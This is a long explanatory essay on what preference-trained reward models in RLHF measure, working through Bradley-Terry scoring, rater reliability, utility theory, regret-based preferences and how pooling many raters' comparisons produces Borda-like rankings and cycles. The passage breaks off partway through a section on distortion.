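# What preference-trained reward models measure, and whether optimising their scores does people any further good

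## How human comparisons become a score that a model maximises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what counts as a good result, such as a helpful reply in conversation. They show pairs of answers to people, called raters, and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to those choices so that it can give any answer a numerical preference score, including answers that nobody has compared. Then they train a chatbot, called the policy, to write answers that get high scores. OpenAI named RLHF as the method behind ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have all used it since.

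The procedure plainly changes what models write, but what the score measures is much less clear. At a minimum, it indicates which of two answers a rater would probably pick. Developers usually also hope that higher-scoring answers are, for example, more often correct, or that they leave users more satisfied on average, or better off. A further good is anything of this kind that is valuable apart from agreement with the recorded comparisons. The training procedure does not show whether raising the score produces any further good.

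### One comparison, from start to finish

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its three stages. A pretrained language model only continues text, so OpenAI first taught it the question-and-answer format on roughly 10,000 examples. It then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

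In an invented example, a man of 58 tells a language model that for two weeks he has felt tightness in his chest when he climbs stairs, and that it goes away when he rests. He asks whether he should worry. The model produces two answers. Answer A warmly puts the tightness down to muscle strain or stress and recommends stretching and more sleep. Answer B says that tightness which comes with effort and eases with rest can be a sign of narrowed arteries around the heart, that he should see a doctor promptly, and that he should call an ambulance if it comes on at rest. B is the sound advice, but a rater with no medical training picks A.

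The comparison adds one record to the training data, consisting of the prompt, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. Some developers ask raters for more detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. To connect such numbers to choices, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

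P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that a rater picks A over B. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

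Training consists of choosing the model's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each record that means lowering the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model initially scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0, it assigns a probability of 35% to the rater's actual choice, A, and the loss is 1.04. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.44. The update raises A's score and lowers B's, and the push is stronger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. Because the same parameters score every answer, other answers that resemble A, perhaps in warmth or confidence, tend to gain as well. A single record does not determine the final scores. If 70 of every 100 raters who saw this pair chose A, the best-fitting gap would be about 0.85 points in A's favour, because the formula gives 70% at that gap.

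At this point the raters drop out. The policy writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the words of the higher-scoring answers more likely next time. The algorithm is trying to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

In this expression, π is the policy, y is its answer to prompt x, and E[ r(x, y) ] is the average preference score over prompts and answers. The starting model is π₀. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy gives answers the same probabilities as the starting model, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight λ (written β in many papers and in Lambert's book) sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy,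 and optimising a proxy hard enough can lower the quality it stands for, a failure known as overoptimisation.

The size of λ strongly affects how often the trained policy writes the preferred answer. At the exact optimum, the odds of A against B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/λ). If A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model writes A one time in four, and the gap is 0.85 as above, then the trained policy writes A a little under two-thirds of the time with λ at 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time with λ at 0.1. In the second case, users almost always get A, although only 70% of raters preferred it. Maximising the score therefore doesn't reproduce the raters' choices, and it enlarges any error in the score in the same way.

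Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023. DPO solves the same problem by training the language model directly on the comparisons, which leaves the score implicit.

### Where human comparisons still enter in 2026

In 2022, RLHF was the central part of training after pretraining. It is now one of several stages, and much of the feedback no longer comes from people.

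When a program can check a result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, developers reward the result directly. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) treats training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage, and reports runs with no KL penalty. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trains on checkable tasks first, then adds a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

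AI models now also do much of the comparing. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, and RLHF then uses those choices. Other developers write a rubric, a checklist for the particular prompt, and have an AI judge mark each answer against it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference data are less noisy than human data but more biased.

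These substitutes often still depend on human choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method that drafts rubrics from labelled preference pairs and checks that each one supports the original preference, so the rubrics restate somebody's comparisons. NVIDIA now uses "generative" reward models, such as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it grades and ranks them. This method differs from Bradley and Terry's, but it can still draw on human comparisons. The training data for NVIDIA's judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) included human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models.

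The label "preference data" can also mislead in the other direction, because developers sometimes decide which answer wins when they build the pair. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA assembled 82,000 pairs, and made some of them by having a stronger model write a bad answer and pairing it with a weaker model's good one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model for a stage it calls RLHF, and collected no new human labels for it.

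Companies still use fresh human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that post-training aims for behaviour in line with the values in a written constitution, and lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA collected new preference data to train a model for chat, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the leading companies give to these data relative to the rest, but Lambert reports that the industry often regards them as a major technical advantage. They matter most where no program can check the answer, as with the question from the man with the tight chest, which has better and worse answers but no test suite.

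### Four steps from a score to a person's good

Suppose the trained policy now sends him answer A, with a high preference score. To get from that score to the claim that A is good for him, someone would have to take four steps:

1. from the score to the choice a rater would make;
2. from that choice to a settled preference, one the rater would keep after reflection and with the relevant facts;
3. from the rater's preference to the user's;
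4. from the user's preference to the user's welfare, meaning how well his life goes for him.

The inference from score to choice is valid if raters who saw the pair would pick A at about the rate the score gap implies. It fails if the reward model has learned to reward a feature that merely accompanied past choices. For example, if chosen answers in the training data tended to open with sympathy, the policy might learn to write four sentences of sympathy and no advice, which would get an excellent score even though any rater would reject it. Developers know about some of reward models' weaknesses. The *Rufus-Air* team kept instruction-following prompts out of its RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints.

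Even an accurate prediction of a rater's choice may be a poor guide to what she wants. The rater picked A after a quick read, but she would have switched to B if someone had told her what tightness on the stairs can mean, so her choice didn't reflect a preference she would stand by. If a rater picks B because she recognises the warning sign, and would pick it again next week, we can infer what she wants from her choice. Lambert stresses in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the interface frames the comparison.

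A paid rater's preferences may differ from the user's. The rater works from instructions and might like answer A's tone, while the man with chest pain would want the blunt answer. For a request to fix a typo, they probably want the same thing. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether their labels carry over to the people who end up using the model. Some companies narrow the gap by asking users directly. ChatGPT, for example, has shown people two answers to their own question and asked which they prefer, though the policy trained on those choices also serves everyone else.

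Finally, the man may want A, go on wanting it, and still be worse off for having it. Reassured, he puts off seeing the doctor and has a heart attack in the spring. If the tightness had been a strained muscle, the same reassurance would have spared him a week of fear and done him good. A comparison made on the spot cannot register harm that comes later. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so training on them may miss users' long-term interests.

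A score can still track correctness or welfare when one of the four steps fails, because failures can cancel each other out. If the company's instructions tell raters to put accuracy above comfort, the rater may pick B against her own taste and against what the man would like to hear. The resulting score would still favour the answer that gets him to a doctor. A failed step removes one reason to trust the score, but whether the score tracks correctness or welfare has to be checked directly.

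### Three readings of the score

Much disagreement about reward models comes from disagreement about what their scores mean. On the most modest reading, a score only predicts which response raters will choose. This reading is closest to the mathematics, since the loss rewards the model for giving high probability to the choices raters made. Lambert likewise describes the output as the relative likelihood that a piece of text is the chosen one. Someone who holds this view needs to show only that scores predict choices, and will treat any claim about quality or benefit as needing separate evidence.

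On a more ambitious reading, the score measures preference satisfaction, or how far an answer gives people what they want. The Bradley-Terry model fits this reading because it assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that choices are noisy reflections of it. If that strength is interpreted as utility, the score measures how much people want each answer. For someone who accepts the preference-satisfaction theory, on which a life goes better to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled, the score is also a rough measure of welfare. This reading requires that, to a reasonable degree, raters' choices reflect their settled preferences and those preferences represent users' preferences. It also requires comparisons to contain enough information to recover strength of preference, which is not guaranteed.

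The score may be fallible evidence of an answer's quality, just as reviews are fallible evidence of a film's quality. Raters often pick an answer because it is clearer or because they can see a mistake in the other one, and recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. The score can then carry information about correctness even though it doesn't measure anyone's utility. How much it carries is an empirical question. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

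The same score can be right under one of these readings and wrong under another. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the reassuring answer and the reward model scores it 0.85 points higher. As a prediction, the score is right. As a measure of preference satisfaction, it is right only if those raters would stand by their choice once they knew what the symptom might mean, and if the man would agree with them. As evidence of quality, it is wrong about this answer. This one case doesn't show how often the score is wrong about other answers, or whether training steers the policy towards the cases where it is wrong.

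## What a score can represent when there is one rater

On the ambitious reading, a preference score measures how much someone wants an answer. This reading is most plausible for a single rater whose tastes never change, and who judges the same pairs so many times that we know exactly how often she picks each answer. Raters who disagree with one another or change their minds raise further problems, but even with this one rater, there are limits to what a score can represent.

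### Scores have no zero

For one prompt, she picks answer A over answer B 73% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each rate into a gap between two scores, equal to the logarithm of the odds:

gap = log( P / (1 − P) )

The first gap is about 1 and the second about 2. Gaps add up, so A leads C by 3, and the model predicts that she will pick A over C 95% of the time. But she might pick A over C only 80% of the time, and then no three scores could reproduce all of her choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that exact scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, as they do in the 95% case (1 + 2 − 3 = 0).

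The scores (3, 2, 0) therefore fit her choices, and so do (103, 102, 100), because adding 100 to every score doesn't change the differences between them. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the added constant can even differ from one prompt to the next without changing any predicted choice. A score of zero therefore doesn't mark the point where an answer stops being worth having. If an answer about chest pain scores 3 and a recipe scores 7, that doesn't mean the recipe is better or that the rater wants it more.

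If the rater only compared answers to the same prompt, her choices don't determine the difference between a reward model's scores for answers to two different prompts. The trained model still gives both answers definite scores, but the difference depends on how the network happens to generalise. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that reward model scores in general support meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

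The missing constant is mostly harmless when training a chatbot. Under the KL penalty, the scores of two answers to a prompt affect the best policy's odds between them only through the difference in scores, which the constant does not change.

Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change the best plan for the worse in tasks that take a variable number of steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple maze in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If we add two points to every step, the agent gains one point per step instead, and its best plan is to stay away from the goal for ever. A rater comparing stretches of behaviour of equal length would make the same choices under either version, so those choices could not show which version was right.

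### A gap shows how reliably she chooses

The size of a gap is harder to interpret than its missing zero. Suppose the rater has a utility u for each answer, meaning a number for how much she wants it, and a choice sharpness β, which is how reliably she picks the option with higher utility. Then

P(A ≻ B) = σ( β · [ u(A) − u(B) ] )

and the score gap is β times the utility gap. If we double all the utilities and halve β, nothing observable changes. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) deals with the same ambiguity in a model that adds up several weighted rewards, by requiring the weights to sum to one. A convention like this is enough if β is the same in every comparison, because then it only sets the unit. It doesn't help if she is sharper about some differences than others.

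The rater compares three versions of the sound answer to the man with tightness in his chest. The clean version tells him to see a doctor promptly, and to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest. The misspelt version adds only a spelling mistake in the first line. The truncated version has the same mistake and omits the sentence about the ambulance. The rater spots the mistake easily and picks the clean version over the misspelt one 95% of the time, which gives a score gap of 2.94. She rarely notices the missing sentence, so she picks the misspelt version over the truncated one only 55% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.20. The fitted scores are 3.14 for the clean version, 0.20 for the misspelt one and 0 for the truncated one. If these scores measured strength of preference, she would care almost fifteen times as much about the spelling as about a sentence that could save the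 man's life.

Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close". In both cases the rater's choices are near 50-50, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small difference in value. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Xing proves that if β can vary from pair to pair, the same choice rates are compatible with any utilities that put the more often chosen answer first in each pair. If the rater may also have leanings unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left, the choice rates are compatible with any utilities.

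Uneven sharpness can even put the answers in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, the rater's utilities for the best, middle and worst of three answers are 2, 1 and 0. She picks the best answer over each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time. This could happen if the middle and worst answers are lists with the same headings, so that she sees at once what the worst one lacks, while the best answer is three dense paragraphs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives scores of about 0.98 for the best answer, 1.11 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. The middle answer scores highest because she picks it over the worst so often.

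### Averaging scores requires another kind of measurement

A policy assigns probabilities to answers, so choosing a policy means choosing a gamble over answers. Training ranks these gambles by their average score, but scores on an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, can't be meaningfully averaged. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between staying safe, for a reward of 0, and taking an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble averages +0.5 if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth 9, so it is worth taking only in the first case. A rater who never makes mistakes would rank the outcomes as win, safe, loss in both cases, so nobody could tell from her ranking whether to take the gamble.

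The standard justification for averaging is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose those preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
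- **Continuity:** if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- **Independence:** if she prefers L to M, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.

If a rater's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its average utility is higher. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so a·u + b, with a greater than 0, represents her preferences equally well. The scale is cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful. They reflect the risks she would accept.

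We can measure utility this way for the three chest-pain answers by setting the truncated version at 0 and the clean one at 1. After pointing out the differences to the rater, we then offer her a choice between the misspelt version for certain and a gamble that gives the clean version with probability p and the truncated one otherwise. Her utility for the misspelt version is the p at which she is indifferent. That p might well be 0.999, since she would hardly risk losing the ambulance sentence to fix a typo. On the scale of preference scores, the misspelt version is only 6% of the way from the truncated version to the clean one (0.20 out of 3.14).

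The two scales can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always writes the misspelt version, and another writes the clean and truncated versions half the time each. The second has the higher average score, 1.57 against 0.20, so training would favour it. But the rater would prefer the first, which is worth 0.999 on the scale based on their choices between gambles, while the second is worth 0.5.

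Preference scores are cardinal too, but the gaps between them come from the rater's errors. If she never erred and always picked A over B, no finite gap between their scores would fit best, because a larger gap would always make her choices more probable. A developer would be justified in averaging such scores if her reliability rose with the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility gap at the same rate in every comparison.

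One theory of attention gives a reason to expect this. Xing assumes that a rater maximises her expected payoff minus the effort of taking in information. Given the facts about two answers, her log-odds of choosing one are then the difference in payoff divided by the effort per unit of information, plus a default tendency. The payoffs are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, because she maximises their expected value. If every difference between answers took the same effort to detect, and she had no default tendency, score gaps would be proportional to differences in utility and averaging would be justified. But a typo takes almost no effort to spot, while noticing a missing warning takes careful reading and some medical knowledge, so averaging is least justified where quality is hard to see.

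Developers could also ask the rater how much she would pay for one answer over another, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes. The paper notes that two earlier methods for using intensity of preference took the intensity from a reward model trained on ordinal choices, which does not solve the problem. Developers could instead ask whether each answer clears a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each answer has an average utility and its own amount of noise. Comparisons alone cannot identify both quantities, but they can be identified if developers also know how often each answer clears two fixed thresholds. Neither method helps if the rater overlooks the missing sentence when she names her price or applies the standard.

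### Whether the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that developers don't need the gaps between scores to be the right size. A reward model is meant to find good answers, and any scores that put the answers in the right order will identify the same best one. For example, squaring a set of positive scores changes the gaps but not which answer scores highest. The paper concludes that a reward model need not predict choice probabilities accurately, and that an ordinary classifier could replace the Bradley-Terry model.

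Their experiments covered more than 12,000 runs, using three open language models, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models replaced human raters, so the true score of every answer was known. The experimenters added labelling errors, which were more common when two true scores were close, then trained Bradley-Terry models and classifiers on the labels. The classifiers were trained to predict whether an answer would win its comparison from that answer alone. Each trained model was used to pick the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the original reward model then scored that answer. The classifiers generally picked better answers. In tests with error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley-Terry models did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

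This is good evidence that a method can find high-scoring answers without estimating choice probabilities well. It can't show that the sizes of the gaps between scores are unimportant in general, because choosing the best of 500 answers uses only their order. Training with a KL penalty does use the sizes. Take the scores (3, 2, 0), a starting model that gives A, B and C equal probability, and λ = 1. The best policy writes B 26% of the time. If the scores were (3, 0.1, 0), which have the same order, it would write B 5% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the best policy approaches always writing A in both cases, so only the order matters for very hard optimisation on one prompt at a time. But a real policy shares its parameters across prompts and sometimes gets better at one kind of answer at the expense of another, and then the sizes of the gaps determine which improvement training favours.

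Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were similar. Comparing across prompts would in principle also link the scores of different prompts, leaving one arbitrary constant for the whole scale instead of one per prompt. But the simulated raters already had a number for every answer. If a person had to choose between a good recipe and a mediocre diagnosis, it isn't clear what she would be judging, and she might just choose the answer to the more important question.

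### She may be judging the decision

So far the rater's choices have depended on how much she values what each answer delivers. Knox and colleagues question this for behaviour that unfolds over several steps. In the usual model, people compare the total reward collected during each stretch of behaviour. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first car has collected more reward so far, because only the second has received a penalty for touching the wall. Most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

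They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. For an action a in situation s,

regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the highest total reward that the agent can expect from that situation onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the highest it can expect after taking that action. The regret of a whole stretch is the sum over its steps. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even when the ticket wins, because it was a bad bet. The researchers tested the idea with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared routes in a delivery game with 50 points for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for running into a sheep. Regret predicted their choices better than collected reward did. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and that comparisons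 based on collected reward sometimes fail to.

If people choose answers in this way, a preference score measures how good a response was as a decision. A rater who knows what tightness on the stairs can mean will pick the advice to see a doctor, even if she later learns that the man had only strained a muscle. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the learned score then approximates the "optimal advantage", which is regret with its sign reversed. The best available action always has an advantage of zero, however good or bad the situation is, so the best replies to someone with an incurable illness and to someone with a typo would both get zero. Such a score can help a policy choose what to write, but it doesn't measure how well the user is doing.

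The distinction between regret and reward often makes no difference for a single answer. If the exchange ends with the answer and its consequences are certain, the two differ only by V* for that prompt, which is the same for both answers and cancels. In a longer conversation, the distinction can matter a lot. A clarifying question gives the user nothing yet, but a rater may choose it because it leads to a better answer two turns later. The score then already includes the later benefit, as far as the rater foresees it. Knox and colleagues think this may help explain why the usual method works well despite its poor model of the rater. They prove that a policy trained on the exact optimal advantage, as though it were reward, still ends up with the right set of best actions.

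This makes the score more useful than it would be if raters looked only at immediate results. It is also harder for the rater, who has to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that she is less likely to do so in fields where she has little expertise.

### When the score does recover her utility

A preference score can measure more than the order in which a rater ranks answers. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the rater's noise, her tastes are stable and her sharpness is constant, then the score is her utility, apart from the choice of unit and the constant for each prompt. A gap of 2 then represents twice the utility difference of a gap of 1, whether or not the two gaps come from the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's scores approach the true ones, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows, even though most answers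 appear in only one comparison. Their proof assumes that true scores vary smoothly with the features of an answer and that few comparisons are extremely one-sided.

The assumed shape of the noise makes little difference in this example. If we replace the logistic function with the normal distribution, as in Thurstone's 1927 model, the rates of 73% and 88% imply that the rater picks A over C 96% of the time instead of 95%. The second gap is then 1.9 times the first, compared with 2 times under Bradley and Terry's formula.

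Constant sharpness is the more doubtful condition. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. The pooled choices followed a logistic curve, much as Bradley and Terry assumed, which suggests that the model can work when every comparison is of the same simple kind. But the slope of the curve varied sixfold between participants, from 0.45 to 2.70. For the same one-step difference, the least sharp participant was right about 61% of the time, which would give a score gap of 0.45, and the sharpest was right about 94% of the time, which would give a gap of 2.70. One rater could vary as much between checking spelling and checking medical advice, though an experiment with bars can't establish that.

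The participants also decided faster when the difference was larger, averaging 1.4 seconds for the largest differences and 2.2 seconds for ties. Xing suggests that companies record response times, because these contain information about the size of a difference that a single choice lacks. That should help when the rater can see the difference, but it seems less likely to help with the missing ambulance sentence, because a rater who doesn't notice the omission has no reason to decide faster.

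Even when a score fits a stable rater's choices perfectly, it includes everything that consistently affects them. If a bulleted layout always adds one point to the log-odds that she chooses an answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits her choices exactly and gives every bulleted answer an extra point. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether she would endorse that point as part of what she wants or reject it as a reading habit.

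## What a score represents when many raters are pooled

Developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many raters, who may want different things. Suppose someone asks how to make a white sauce. Answer A gives the quantities in two lines, and answer B explains every step. Experienced cooks make up 60% of the raters, and they prefer A by 0.3 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% are beginners, who prefer B by 0.9. If every rater has a choice sharpness β of 10, an experienced cook picks A 95% of the time, since σ(3) = 0.95, and a beginner almost never does, since σ(−9) = 0.0001. In the pooled data, the share of comparisons that A wins is

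0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−9) = 0.572

The reward model therefore scores A higher by log(0.572 / 0.428), or 0.29 points. But average utility is 0.18 higher for B, because 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.18.

The gap of 0.29 doesn't describe anyone's preferences. A reward model fitted only to the experienced cooks would put A ahead by 3 points, and one fitted only to the beginners would put B ahead by 9. The gap also isn't the average of the two weighted by group size, which would be 1.8 points in B's favour. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled score as the utility of a "mythical user".

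The pooled win rate doesn't reveal the disagreement either. If every rater preferred A by 0.029, A would also win 57% of comparisons and would then be the better answer on average. With only one comparison from each rater, the two populations look the same. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from a 2025 proof that one comparison per user is not enough to recover average utility, and asks how many repeated comparisons would be enough.

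### Scores follow the share of comparisons won

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled scores rank three or more answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning a comparison against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a single best fit.

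*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the case without the penalty. At the best fit, the share of comparisons that the model predicts each answer will win equals the share it actually wins. Against a fixed set of opponents, a higher score always means a higher predicted share, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

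For example, a user asks for comments on a poem, and the model writes three: one blunt, one balanced and one gushing. Of 100 raters who never make mistakes, 55 rank them blunt, balanced, gushing, and 45 rank them balanced, gushing, blunt. The blunt comment wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the others. The balanced comment wins 45% against the blunt one and 100% against the gushing one, for an average of 72.5%. The balanced comment gets the highest fitted score, about 0.53, compared with 0 for the blunt one and −0.99 for the gushing one, although a majority prefers the blunt comment to either alternative.

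That may well be a good result, since nobody ranks the balanced comment last and 45 raters rank the blunt one last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes it as favouring consensus and smoothing over sharp disagreement, but sometimes overriding a majority.

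The influence of the gushing comment, which no rater ranks first, is harder to defend. Without it, the blunt comment would score higher than the balanced one, because it beats the balanced one 55 to 45. If the model had written three nearly identical gushing comments, the balanced comment's average would rise to 86%. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often the model wrote each kind of answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the developer has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

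The scores also depend on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many record only the majority's choice for each pair. If that were done here, the blunt comment would win every comparison and score highest. The 55 raters who favour it could also put it first by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the gushing comment to the balanced one, the balanced comment's average would fall to 45%, and the blunt one would come first with 55%.

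Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for each answer. These conditions are plausible when disagreement comes mostly from small quirks or inattention. They fail in the white sauce example because the people who prefer B feel much more strongly than the people who prefer A.

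The Borda count doesn't reflect such differences because it averages an answer's percentile in each rater's own ranking. A rater's first choice gets the same credit whether she badly needs it or only slightly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but hurts the low-income students a lot. But the researchers warn that giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a pooled score partly prevents that.

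A real reward model's scores can't be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports that if scores must be a linear function of fixed features, a Bradley-Terry model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model is fitted to all comparisons at once, so getting a unanimous one wrong may improve the fit to the rest. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Micha also describes a voting-based method that always ranks an answer higher when every rater prefers it.

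### Cycles that no score can fit

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled choices exactly, even though every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as brief, thorough, funny. Another third rank them thorough, funny, brief, and the rest rank them funny, brief, thorough. Then two-thirds of raters prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, two-thirds prefer the thorough one to the funny one, and two-thirds prefer the funny one to the brief one. The log-odds of these three preferences add up to 2.08, but they would have to add up to zero for any scores to fit exactly. The best-fitting scores are all equal and predict a tie in every comparison.

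Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same win rates to show that the problem also depends on which answers a reward model can distinguish. If the model's only feature is whether an answer is long, it must give the brief answer and the funny answer the same score, although raters prefer the funny one two-thirds of the time. Richer features separate all three answers, but no set of scores can reproduce the full cycle of preferences among them.

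One paper measures how much worse a reward model predicts choices than a predictor that knows every pooled win rate, and proves that this shortfall is the sum of two terms. The first, the embedding loss, comes from treating different answers as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single scale. In experiments with simulated raters, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, more detailed representations reduced the first term and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which the researchers take as evidence that a representation can be too detailed.

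However, a richer representation that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can reproduce the coarser one's scores exactly, so its best possible fit can't be worse. Any rise in total error must come from restrictions on the scores, such as those in the paper's lower bound, or from imperfect fitting. With better features, disagreement between raters can still account for a larger part of the error, and no reward model that gives each answer a single score can remove that part.

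Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single scale with a model that predicts which of two answers a randomly chosen rater would pick. It then looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. For a fixed list of answers, with no KL penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting method that chooses between options at random with set probabilities. In the cycle above, the policy would write each answer a third of the time.

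If one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always chooses it. It would write the blunt comment on the poem, whereas a pooled score favours the balanced one. If the 55 raters barely minded which comment they got and the other 45 hated the blunt one, average utility would favour the balanced comment, and Nash learning would do worse than standard training. Nash learning doesn't help with the white sauce either, because A wins 57% of comparisons and both Nash learning and a pooled score would choose it.

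### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = (highest achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy)

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. The distortion of a training method is the worst ratio over all possible populations of users, assuming that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model with the same β. In the white sauce example, if each person gets nothing from the answer they like less, A is worth 0.18 on average and B 0.36, so a policy that always writes A has a distortion of 2.

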